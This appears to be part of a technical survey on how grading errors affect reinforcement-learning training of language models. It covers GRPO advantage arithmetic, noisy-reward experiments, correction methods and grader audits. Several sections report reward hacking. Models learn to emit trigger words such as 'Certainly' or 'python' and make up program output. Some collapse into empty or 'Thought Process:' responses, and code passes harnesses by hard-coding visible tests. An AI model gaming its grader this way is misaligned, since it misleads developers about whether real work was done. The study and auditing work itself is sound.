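Some variation remains even after filtering. Li and colleagues still saw differences in the order of file-system listings. Their training method returns to an earlier point in a rollout, tries a different action and compares the final results. To test the effect of such noise, they replaced the output of some replayed steps with output sampled from earlier reruns. The trained model solved 36.2% of SWE-bench Verified with no added noise, 35.6% with 5% of steps affected and 34.8% with 10%. Ordinary GRPO reached 33.4%.

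The decline is small, and each figure comes from a single training run. The noise affected only the replayed steps, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would fare if 5% or 10% of its rewards were wrong.

### How sandbox limits move scores

Time and memory limits matter more when the model works as an agent. It runs commands in the sandbox while solving the task, so a memory shortage can ruin its work before the grader runs. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compared setups with different resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents. Scores differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the fewest resources (p < 0.01). Leading models on such benchmarks are often only a few points apart.

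Terminal-Bench has since adopted Anthropic's method for choosing limits. For version 4.0, its developers gave the tasks far more time, processing power and memory than needed, then chose limits that didn't affect the scores. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0, and most of the remaining errors are refusals or responses that exceed the output limit. The same calibration would work for a training set, although generous limits use more computing resources when every rollout needs its own sandbox.

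## What grading errors do to the training signal

GRPO compares each reward with the group's mean, so a single grading error changes the advantage of every rollout in the group. Over a training run, the damage depends on how often errors occur and whether they affect single rollouts or whole groups.

### One wrong grade in a group of eight

Suppose three of eight rollouts are correct and the grader makes no errors. The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ −0.77.

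Now suppose the grader rejects one of the correct rollouts, perhaps because it can't match 45° with π/4. The mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.433. The rejected rollout's advantage is now −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58 instead of +1.29, so the update makes a correct solution less likely. The advantages of the other two correct rollouts rise to +1.73, and the five wrong ones are penalized less.

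| Grader's errors | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.29 | | | −0.77 |
| Rejects one correct rollout | +1.73 | −0.58 | | −0.58 |
| Accepts one wrong rollout | +1.00 | | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Both | +1.29 | −0.77 | +1.29 | −0.77 |

The last row has the same advantages as the first, but two of them are assigned to the wrong rollouts. A log of rewards and advantages would be identical in both cases.

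Rejecting correct rollouts does more harm when they are rare. If only one of eight rollouts is correct, it should get an advantage of +2.65. If the grader rejects it, every reward is 0 and the group contributes nothing to the update. Early in the *TinyV* training runs, about three in ten of the prompts with no accepted rollout had a correct one that the grader rejected.

### How random errors weaken the signal

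The average effect over many groups is easy to calculate if the errors are random. Let r* be the reward a rollout deserves, 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and let r be the reward the grader gives. A correct rollout earns 1 − FN on average, where FN is the false-negative rate, and a wrong one earns FP, the false-positive rate. Both cases fit one formula:

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = \text{FP} + (1 - \text{FP} - \text{FN})\,r^* = \text{FP} + J\,r^*$$

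If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the mean reward is FP + Jp. Subtracting this mean leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] - (\text{FP} + Jp) = J\,(r^* - p)$$

The false-positive rate adds the same amount to every response's expected reward, so subtracting the mean reward removes that amount. This leaves the signal from a perfect grader, multiplied by J. With error rates of 5% and 10%, J is 1 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.85. If three in eight responses are correct, a correct one earns on average 0.531 more than the mean, compared with 0.625 under a perfect grader.

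GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which the errors also change. Rad and colleagues show that the average advantage of correct rollouts exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards the grader gives. The table applies this formula to the same grader and a large group.

| Responses that are correct | Gap with a perfect grader | Gap with errors | Share of the gap that remains |
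|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.59 | 2.93 | 64% |
| 37.5% | 2.07 | 1.76 | 85% |
| 95% | 4.59 | 2.43 | 53% |

On very hard or very easy problems, nearly all the true rewards are the same, so σ is small and GRPO magnifies the exceptions when it divides by σ. A few grading errors raise σ considerably and obscure those exceptions. When only 5% of responses are correct, this grader gives more than half of its rewards to wrong answers, even though it accepts only one wrong answer in twenty. Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, loses 15% of the gap at every level of difficulty.

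### Learning, drift and collapse

Rad and colleagues extend this calculation to a whole training run. If w is the probability of a wrong answer and η is the learning rate, their simplest equation for the change in w is

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\bigl[w(1-w)\bigr]^2$$

J is the only factor on the right that can be negative. If J is above zero, wrong answers gradually disappear. If J is zero, the model drifts without improving, and if J is below zero, wrong answers replace correct ones. Under this equation, a model that never finds a correct answer also can't start learning, because w = 1 makes the right-hand side zero.

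According to this theory, random errors with a positive J slow training but don't change its end result. Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes about twice as many steps when J is 0.5. The delay grows as the model's error rate nears zero, because the error rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² if the grader gives no false negatives, but only 1/t if it gives any. By these formulas, training with the J = 0.85 grader would take roughly 1.8 times as long as training with a perfect one to reduce wrong answers to 1%, and 18 times as long to reduce them to 0.01%.

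To test the theory, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with GRPO and randomly flipped the rewards of individual rollouts. The table gives averages over five runs. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
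| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results change direction at J = 0, as the theory predicts. It is unclear whether the noisy runs would eventually catch up, because training stopped after 1,410 steps, while scores were still rising. The collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly severe for such a small negative value. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model wrote longer responses, which hit the length limit and scored 0, so the true J was lower than −0.1.

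At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues link this to the 1/t and 1/t² rates, but those rates favor the grader with only false positives, which did worse. The J/σ formula explains the result better. On a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, J/σ is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives, because accepting 70% of wrong answers makes σ much larger. In groups of eight, the values are closer, at about 0.75 and 0.60, because the grader with only false negatives accepts no answers in most groups.

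#### With a KL penalty

Many training runs add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference model, usually the model before training. Training settles where the reward and the penalty balance, so a weaker reward signal leaves the trained model closer to the reference model. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati et al., 2025) proves that, with this penalty, random grading errors make the final accuracy strictly lower, though still higher than the reference model's if J is positive.

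They express the probability of a correct answer after each round of training in terms of its value p before the round:

$$p_{\text{next}} = \left[1 + \frac{1-p_{\text{ref}}}{p_{\text{ref}}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{J}{\beta\,\sigma}\right)\right]^{-1}$$

Here p_ref is the reference model's accuracy, β is the weight of the penalty, and σ depends on p. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 30% of the time and both error rates are 25%. With β = 0.5, applying the formula repeatedly leads to an accuracy of about 77%, compared with nearly 100% for a perfect grader. With β = 0.04, both graders lead to an accuracy near 100%. The formula assumes each round finds the exact optimum, so real training with a small β could fall well short of that accuracy in a limited number of steps.

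### Why flipped-reward experiments disagree

In published experiments with random grading errors, the results range from almost no drop in score to a complete failure to learn. The table compares each noisy run with its clean counterpart. Some scores are the best reached during training, and others are final scores.

| Experiment | Model and task | What each flip affected | KL penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
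| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, math | All rollouts for a question | No | 3.8 points lost at 40% flips |
| Lv and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, math | All rollouts for a question | No | Accuracy fell to 0 at 30% flips |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, Python | All rollouts in a group | No | Under 1 point lost at up to 20% flips |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, Python | Single rollouts | No | 3.6 points lost at 10% flips |
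| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Python | Single rollouts | No | 2.2 points lost at J = 0.7 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Several models | Single rollouts | Yes | 0.2 to 30.7 points lost |

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 math problems. When they flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without flips. When they flipped the rewards for 50%, where J is zero, training collapsed.

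Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, used GRPO on MBPP, with a reward equal to the fraction of tests passed. The average score at two late checkpoints was within 1 point of the clean run's 89.0% at every flip rate from 5% to 20%, and 2.0 points below it at 30%. The best score during training was 8.3 points lower than the clean run's at a 40% flip rate and 30.1 points lower at 50%.

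These results come from a revision of the paper. Gupta and Joshi quote the earlier version, which reported a loss of under 2 points at up to 15% flips. The revised estimates are still imprecise because there are only 90 validation problems. At 20% flips, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

#### Whole groups or single rollouts

Flipping every grade in a group reverses the sign of every advantage. In the group with three correct rollouts, the five wrong ones would get +0.77 and the three correct ones −1.29. If this happens with probability f, the average advantage is (1 − 2f) times the clean one, so a 10% flip rate leaves 80% of the signal, whatever the model's accuracy.

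Flipping single rollouts at the same rate also gives J = 0.8, but it can also change σ. On a problem that the model solves 95% of the time, only about half of the clean gap between correct and wrong rollouts remains. Single flips also add noise to groups that should have no effect. If all 16 rollouts in a group are correct, which is common late in training, flipping the whole group sets every reward to 0 and leaves every advantage at 0. With 10% single flips, the grader has an 81% chance of rejecting at least one rollout, and each rejected rollout gets a large negative advantage.

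Plesner and colleagues found this difference in training. At a 10% flip rate, the best Qwen3-8B score was 89.1% with group flips and 86.4% with single flips, compared with 90.0% without noise. Results for GLM4-9B were similar, although the single-flip results rest on one or two runs per model. Lv and colleagues used group flips because they expected single flips to slow learning but barely affect the final result, yet for GRPO, group flips now look like the easier test.

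The experiments by Plesner and colleagues can't show whether false positives or false negatives do more harm. The researchers tried 25 combinations of the two rates, but decided at random only once per group whether each kind of error would occur. If only one kind occurs, all tested rollouts in the group get the same reward, and if both occur, the rewards reverse. Swapping the two rates therefore leaves the advantages essentially unchanged.

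#### The model and the score

Llama's failure at 30% flips is harder to explain, because J is still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Part of the reason may be PPO, which compares each reward with a prediction from a second network instead of the group's mean, so flipping the rewards for a group of wrong answers does affect the update. With 30% flips, the predicted reward for a problem the model never solves should settle near 0.3. The wrong answers then get an advantage of +0.7 when their rewards flip and −0.3 otherwise. These advantages average to zero, but they add a lot of noise for a weak model that fails most problems.

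Qwen2.5 may also make noisy training look more effective than it is. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward for using 40 phrases such as "we know that", without checking any answers, and the model still peaked at 70.21% on MATH-500. Most of the rise from 5% to 72% therefore doesn't require correct grades. Clean grading scored only about 5.6 points higher than the phrase reward, and the run with 40% of grades flipped lost 3.8 of those points.

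*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) notes that gains from noisy or random rewards on Qwen2.5 don't transfer to the Llama or OLMo model families, possibly because Qwen's earlier training data included the test problems. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. However, in *Mirage or Method?* (2025), rewards unrelated to correctness also helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic task.

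A similar problem affects the MBPP results. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 48.7%, partly because many responses didn't finish within the length limit. Plesner and colleagues gave a reward of −0.25 to responses without a code block and never flipped this penalty. This probably explains why the model still reached 59.9% with 50% flips, when the test results carried no information on average.

According to Gupta and Joshi, El Mansouri and colleagues combined several conditions that make noise more harmful: they flipped rewards independently, used a KL penalty, trained for a fixed number of epochs, and left out ratio clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the score of the model trained on noisy rewards by about 6 points. The setup may therefore account for part of the 30.7-point loss, the largest in a range that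 starts at 0.2 points.

### Are errors within a group independent?

The eight rollouts in a group answer the same question, often in the same form. If the grader can't parse a particular interval, it will probably reject every correct rollout that contains it. The group then contributes nothing to the training signal, whereas independent errors would usually leave some correct rollouts with a reward.

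Xin estimated how strongly errors cluster in 24,998 groups of eight responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B. The measure is the intraclass correlation, which compares the variation between groups (MS_B) with the variation within them (MS_W):

$$\rho = \frac{\text{MS}_B - \text{MS}_W}{\text{MS}_B + (k-1)\,\text{MS}_W}$$

Here k is the group size. The correlation would be 0 if errors were spread independently over all rollouts, and 1 if every group had either no errors or only errors. Xin's estimate is 0.53, with a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.56. A formula from survey sampling converts this into an effective number of independent observations:

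$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho} = \frac{8}{1 + 7 \times 0.53} \approx 1.7$$

If the estimate is right, eight rollouts contain about as much information about the grader's errors as 1.7 independent ones, and larger groups would help little. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. A partial test on a 7B model gave an overall correlation of 0.66, but that model was also compressed, so its size may not explain the result.

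Xin points out that differences between prompts could produce the same correlation. Suppose the grader never errs on half of the prompts and errs 70% of the time on the other half, and that errors on the same prompt are independent. The pooled correlation would be about 0.54. Corrections would still be valid if they used a separate error rate for each prompt, but not if they used a single rate for the whole dataset.

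More basically, it is unclear what the 0.53 measures. Xin calculated it from the graders' verdicts and the reference answers, without the human labels used elsewhere in the study, and a rejection alone doesn't show that the grader made a mistake. If the calculation counted every rejection as an error, the result would mostly reflect how consistently the model solves or fails the same problem. The responses were very consistent, with about 65% of groups earning eight identical rewards, compared with the 9% expected if every problem had the same pass rate.

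#### Recomputing the advantages

Xin also used the stored responses to recompute each group's advantages under four rule-based graders. Switching from exact text matching to the most flexible grader changed the sign of at least one advantage in 0.83% of groups, the highest figure for any pair of graders. About two thirds of the groups had no signal under either grader, so this is roughly 2.5% of the remaining groups.

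This replay is a way to check whether a change of grader would matter without any new training. But it can't detect errors that all the graders share. A stronger model with more varied correct answers would probably produce more disagreements.

### Correcting the gradient

If the error rates are known, an algorithm can compensate for them on average. Gupta and Joshi describe two such corrections by Cai and colleagues. The backward correction reverses the formula for the expected reward:

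$$\hat r = \frac{r - \text{FP}}{J}$$

If the grader accepts 5% of wrong rollouts and rejects 10% of correct ones, the corrected reward is 1.12 for an accepted rollout and −0.06 for a rejected one. Correct rollouts then average exactly 1 and wrong ones 0. The correction requires knowing both error rates, and it amplifies random variation more as J (1 minus the sum of the error rates) shrinks. At J = 0.2, it multiplies the difference between accepted and rejected rollouts by five, including differences caused by grading errors.

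This correction has to come after GRPO's normalization, which would otherwise cancel it, because subtracting the mean removes the shift and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scaling. To recover the clean advantages on average, the algorithm must also replace the noisy standard deviation with an estimate of the clean one. If the grader accepts a share q of the responses to a prompt, the share that are correct is (q − FP)/J, and the clean standard deviation can be calculated from that share.

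No such correction can fix the errors within an individual group. In the group of eight, the rejected correct rollout still has a negative advantage after the algorithm divides it by J. If J is the same for every prompt, dividing by it amounts to taking larger steps with a relatively weaker KL penalty. Adam, the usual optimizer, already adjusts for the overall size of the gradient, so the correction may matter mostly through the KL penalty and the standard deviation.

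The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate (FN) to reweight rollouts so that the average update points in the right direction. One set of weights that does this is FN for accepted rollouts and FN − 1 for rejected ones, which gives 0.1 and −0.9 when the false-negative rate is 10%. A correct rollout's average weight is then 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. With a false-positive rate of 5%, a wrong rollout's average weight is 0.05 × 0.1 − 0.95 × 0.9 = −0.85, or −J. The model therefore learns by making wrong answers less likely, and the false-positive rate affects only how fast it learns.

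Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a small judge, so the estimate depends on the judge's accuracy. In the earlier example, where 60 of the 440 rejected responses are correct, a perfect judge would give an estimate of about 10%. A judge as lenient as the language model that Cai and colleagues tested on MATH-500 would give about 24%.

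In an experiment with artificial false negatives that depended on answer format, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real graders, the gains over a rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues raised scores by up to 6.7 points on math and 1.5 on code by correcting the rewards from existing reward models. They estimated the error rates from labelled examples, which developers would need to update as the model's responses change.

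This approach fails when the reference answer is wrong. If the stored answer to the die problem is 1/3, J is negative on that prompt, because only a wrong answer can earn the reward. Dividing by a positive average for the whole dataset doesn't change the sign, so the update still points the wrong way. Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on references taken from a model's own wrong answers, and it failed even with the true noise rates. Bridgewater (2026), summarizing their work, reports that training on such references lowers test accuracy by over 9%.

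Gupta and Joshi also found no test of either correction on false positives that the model can learn to trigger. If the model learned to trigger them, the false-positive rate would rise during training, and a correction based on an earlier estimate would be out of date.

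## How models adapt their output to the grader

If a grader rejects every answer outside a box, the model can avoid this error by boxing its answers more often, and training pushes it to do so. But nothing the model writes can change the error rate of a grader that rejects one correct answer in ten at random.

Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct, and two of the correct rollouts and two of the wrong ones box their answers. The table shows the advantages under a perfect grader, a grader that can read only boxed answers, and a grader that rejects two of the four correct answers at random.

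| Rollouts (two of each kind) | Perfect grader | Reads only boxes | Random rejections, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, boxed | +1 | +1.73 | +0.58 |
| Correct, unboxed | +1 | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| Wrong, boxed | −1 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Wrong, unboxed | −1 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Both faulty graders reject half of the correct answers, so both have J = 0.5. When the rejections are random, boxed and unboxed rollouts each have an average advantage of zero, and the update favors neither format. When the grader reads only boxed answers, boxed rollouts have an average advantage of +0.58 and unboxed ones −0.58, so the update makes boxed answers more common.

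Training tends to remove the false negatives that a model can avoid and multiply the false positives that it can trigger. As the model learns to box its answers, fewer correct ones are marked wrong, and the false-negative rate drops towards zero. Systematic false positives become more common because the model earns more reward by writing whatever triggers them.

### Decimal sums with errors added on purpose

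In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of error by adding them to a perfect grader. The model solved sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, taken from Reasoning Gym, a library that generates practice problems. A program can check these sums exactly, so the researchers could choose which errors to add and still track the model's true accuracy.

Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B were trained for 500 steps, with four rollouts per problem and no repeated problems. The table shows how often each model solved new problems on a single attempt after training.

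| Error added to the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects responses that contain `\[` | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects responses that lack `\[` | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
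| Accepts any response with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The middling scores near the bottom probably overstate how much Qwen learned. The untrained model already scored 53.3% when sampled at a lower temperature, which makes it choose its most likely words more often.

### Formats that the grader rejects

The LaTeX marker `\[` opens a displayed formula, and models trained with the perfect grader use it often. When the grader rejected every response that contained it, both models first stopped using it and then learned the arithmetic almost as well as they did with the perfect grader.

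The opposite rule, which required the marker, left OLMo about nine points short. Egashira and colleagues say that rejecting formats generally causes a delay, and OLMo may not have had time to catch up. The learning rate fell during the run, so a late start could lose accuracy that a longer run would recover.

In the most extreme test, the grader rejected any response that a language-detection library classified as English, which at first included nearly every correct answer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the library misclassify its responses. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than in the other runs.

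The models could adapt only because they could find a kind of response that the grader accepted. If a grader fails on every answer to a certain type of question, for example because its parser crashes on sets, no change of format helps and the model learns nothing from those questions. This may be one reason why repairing false negatives in *TinyV* raised final scores as well as speeding up training.

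### Near misses

With a 10% tolerance, the grader accepts anything from about 71.7 to 87.6 for the sum above, whose correct answer is 79.637. The false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 within about 50 steps. Almost every rollout then earned the reward, which left few groups with differences in reward to learn from, and progress stalled. Accuracy didn't fall, because getting close to the right answer doesn't conflict with getting it exactly right.

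Egashira and colleagues then cut the accepted range in half, keeping only the part above or only the part below the correct answer. This grader accepts fewer wrong answers, yet training with it went worse, especially for OLMo. With a symmetric range, the correct answer is the safest target because it lies in the middle. If the grader accepts only 79.637 to 87.6, a model that makes small errors in both directions earns more reward by aiming too high, for example at 83. Judged by error rates measured before training, the half-range grader would have wrongly seemed the better of the two.

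The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B fared worse than the two main models. Its accuracy collapsed at every tolerance tested except the smallest, 10⁻⁴, where it stalled. The Qwen2.5-Math and PRIME graders also use a tolerance of 10⁻⁴. Long decimals are an unusually bad case for such a tolerance, because an answer with a mistake in the last few digits still passes. Most competition problems have short exact answers, so wrong answers rarely fall within the tolerance, but a training set full of long decimals or large integers could have the same problem.

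### Words that earn a reward

The two keyword graders differ only in the word they reward. When the grader rewarded "Certainly", the models began their responses with that word and then mostly reasoned correctly. When it rewarded "python", they wrote Python-like code and made up its output, because they had no interpreter to run it. In one example, the made-up result for the sum above is about −33.05.

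Neither rule rejects any correct answers, so J can't be negative. The theory for random errors would then predict no progress at worst, but Qwen's accuracy fell from 20.6% to 0.6%. The model had learned both the word and the behavior that came with it.

To predict which words are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a pattern t:

$$C(t) = \operatorname{mean}\left(A^*_i \text{ over all rollouts } i \text{ that contain } t\right)$$

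Here A* is the advantage a rollout would get from a perfect grader. In a group of eight rollouts, four of them correct, A* is +1 for the correct ones and −1 for the wrong ones. A phrase that appears in three correct rollouts and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of (3 − 1)/4 = +0.5. If it appears in one correct rollout and three wrong ones, the value is −0.5.

They estimated this for three-token phrases in 9,216 responses from untrained OLMo, then ran 51 training runs, each with a grader that accepted any response containing one chosen phrase. Four of the runs show the range of results. The last column gives the average reward a perfect grader would have given at the end of each run.

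| Phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Learned behavior | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | Uses the phrase in ordinary working | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | Uses the phrase in ordinary working | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | Repeats the prompt and never answers | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | Solves the problem without the phrase | 0.89 |

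Phrases with a positive conditional advantage became more common and led to a plateau. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused a collapse if they were common at the start, but did little harm if they were rare.

The phrase's frequency probably matters because its reward advantage shrinks as the model gets better at arithmetic. A response with the phrase always earns 1, while other responses earn 1 only when they are correct, which is about a fifth of the time at first. If the phrase is rare, most of this advantage may disappear before the phrase becomes common.

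Tests with an unreliable trigger fit this explanation. When "python" was wrongly rewarded only half the time, the models ignored it and trained almost normally. At 80%, Qwen started to collapse but began to recover after about 100 steps. Correct arithmetic can eventually succeed more than 80% of the time on this task, so it eventually earns more reward than the trigger.

Conditional advantage is more useful for explaining than for predicting, because calculating it requires a correct grader and a guess about which pattern to check. It also measures only a correlation. The phrase "Let me verify" is harmless in itself, and the model may write it more often when it is struggling. All the tested phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's responses, so even a "rare" phrase appeared in about one response in twenty.

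### What occasional correct grading repairs

A developer may be able to use a correct grader for part of a run. When Egashira and colleagues used one on every tenth step, most of the runs that had plateaued were only delayed. The "python" run still collapsed, slightly more slowly, and preventing the collapse required correct grading on every second step.

In most cases, the models kept the trigger and combined it with correct work. Every rollout then passes the faulty grader, so the steps that use it produce no advantages, and nearly all the learning happens on the correctly graded steps. If half of all steps need a correct grader, finding and fixing the fault probably takes less work than training with both graders.

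### How far the arithmetic results reach

The main results held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But all the experiments use one arithmetic task, and most of the grading errors occur every time their trigger appears. Ordinary graders have several faults at once, whose combined effect can be hard to predict. For example, one grader accepted "Certainly" but rejected all answers in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, where it did not need the word, and its learning was only delayed, while OLMo collapsed completely.

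Some triggers are also hard for models to learn. When the grader accepted any response whose length fell within a set range, the false-positive rate mostly stayed below 30% and training was only delayed. The effect was worse for lengths around 300, which is close to the average length that models reach with a perfect grader.

### Formats learned from ordinary graders

Gupta and Joshi, citing the xVerify paper, report that models learn to append `\boxed{}` to satisfy Math-Verify. This is the mildest real example, since the box adds a few tokens and leaves the reasoning before it unchanged.

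Other graders have rewarded output that replaces the reasoning. Gupta and Joshi describe a run with a language model as judge in which 94% of responses became the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses. Rule-based graders can also reward output that replaces the reasoning. One logic benchmark asks for a general rule but checks only the labels that the rule predicts. On up to 74% of its hard tasks, one model listed the labels instead of finding a rule. In Zhang's experiment with the weak MBPP tests, however, false positives did not increase.

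Models may also settle on a single format when the grader accepts several. Xin cites an anonymous 2026 study in which one model used one format for over 99% of its responses under certain rewards. Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Optimization Prefers the Path of Least Resistance*, examined a similar effect in six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. One of their rewards required a thinking block followed by an answer block, while the other also accepted several alternating blocks or an answer block alone.

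With the flexible reward, every run ended with the model writing only the answer block. The strict reward gave higher accuracy in 21 of 24 comparisons, and its average gain across all 24 was 3.6 points. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B scored 92.4% with the strict reward and 85.5% with the flexible one.

The models probably moved some of their reasoning into the answer block, where the rule allowed any text. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that the models dropped explicit reasoning, which may go too far, because 85.5% would be surprisingly high for a model of this size with no written working. The models do seem to have dropped some reasoning, since responses became much shorter in the run whose lengths the paper plots.

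In a further test, three formats of increasing complexity earned the same reward, and each response could be rewarded for only one of them. In every run, the model settled on the simplest, a plain box. The researchers call this a bias towards the easiest reward. A simpler explanation is that the model already produces the simplest format most often before training, so that format earns the most rewards early on and becomes more common first.

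### Formats that spread because they are more accurate

A model can come to overuse one format even if the grader makes no errors. *ARM* (2025) trained a model to reason in several styles, from short to long, and found that under GRPO with a reward for accuracy alone, the model overused the most accurate style, even on tasks that didn't need it. To counter this, *ARM* increased the reward for styles that were rare within a group, then gradually reduced this bonus so that it didn't end up favoring a less accurate style.

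*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes a more harmful case. During training, Qwen2.5-Math models switched almost entirely from reasoning in code to reasoning in prose. Prose was initially more accurate on AIME and MATH-500, but code was more accurate on Minerva, and the paper suggests that the loss of code reasoning lowered the Minerva score. A format can therefore have a positive conditional advantage on some problems and a negative one on others, which an average over the whole training set would hide.

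### When a learned format displaces reasoning

A format is most likely to be harmless if it only marks an answer the model has already worked out. Learning the format can account for much of the early improvement. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) rewarded any answer the grader could parse, right or wrong, and scores still rose considerably. The average over six benchmarks was 28.7, compared with 35.9 when the reward depended on correctness.

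Sanyal and colleagues' experiments with an answer block suggest that formats are riskier when they determine how much working the model writes. *DeepSeek-R1* adds a separate reward for putting the reasoning between thinking tags, which encourages the model to keep an explicit place for it. However, the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that format rewards make responses less varied, although they improve results on benchmarks such as GSM8K.

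Even requiring only a boxed answer can harm training if the model rarely writes one and the penalty for omitting it is severe. SimpleRL-Zoo's penalty of −1 for a missing format held back Llama-3.1-8B in this way. In the group of eight from the start of this section, suppose a boxed answer earns 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, and any unboxed answer earns −1. The correct boxed rollouts then get an advantage of +1.51, the wrong boxed rollouts get +0.30, and all the unboxed rollouts get −0.90, including the two that solved the problem.

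## Auditing a grader before and during training

An audit starts before training with constructed test cases whose correct grades are known. These can reveal many of the faults described so far. The audit then moves to sampled rollouts, because other faults show up only in the model's own responses. It continues during training because some faults appear only after training has changed those responses.

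### Test cases with known grades

The easiest test is to write each reference answer in the format the prompt requests and grade it against itself. Any rejection means that either the grader or the reference is faulty. According to a Hugging Face figure that Xin cites, one standard harness accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers. At that rate, a grader would give no reward to even an exact copy of the reference on 600 problems in a training set of 10,000.

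The next test runs the grader on rewritten reference answers. The grader should accept rewrites that keep the meaning, like those in Xin's audit, and reject rewrites that change it, for example by adding 1, flipping a sign, dropping one of two roots or closing an open interval. The set should include integers above 10,000, where a relative tolerance starts to accept off-by-one answers. Writing down beforehand which forms the grader is supposed to handle, as Xin did, helps avoid arguments about the specification when the grader rejects an answer.

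Audit results should list crashes separately from rejections. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, ran 80 faulty tool calls (structured requests to another program) through jsonschema, a library that checks such requests against a template. It could not parse any of them and so accepted none, which would look like a perfect score if crashes were counted as rejections. Where a grader returns no verdicts for some form of answer, Xin reports "N/A" instead of a false-positive rate of zero.

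Ray also compares a permissive grader with a strict one, looks at the cases that only the permissive one accepts, and adds the strict grader's checks one at a time to see which ones matter. A deliberately buggy math grader, which took the first number in the response, accepted 83% of wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 23%, a check for contradictory answers made no difference, and a tighter numeric comparison reduced it to zero. Ray wrote the cases to trigger these particular bugs, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often an ordinary grader errs.

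In the same study, Math-Verify accepted 10 of the 60 answers that Ray counted as wrong. In all 10, the right value appeared in prose without a final-answer marker. A stricter SymPy grader accepted none of the 60, but it could parse only 76% of all the cases, compared with 90% for Math-Verify.

For code, the harness should accept the reference solution and at least one correct program written differently. It should reject programs that hard-code the visible tests, print the expected text instead of returning it, use the wrong function name, or fail on an edge case. Ray tried 16 such programs on a harness that ran only the visible tests and counted printed text as a pass. That harness accepted all 16, while one with hidden tests rejected them all.

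The last constructed cases are broken inputs. The grade matters here, but so does the log entry, since a bare 0 hides the cause.

| Input | Reward | Log entry |
|---|---|---|
| Empty response | 0 | no answer |
| Response cut off before the box | 0 | truncated |
| Box with broken LaTeX | 0 | parse error |
| Program that never stops | 0 | timeout |
| Correct answer, unreadable reference | none | bad reference |
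| Correct program, sandbox down | none, after retries | infrastructure |

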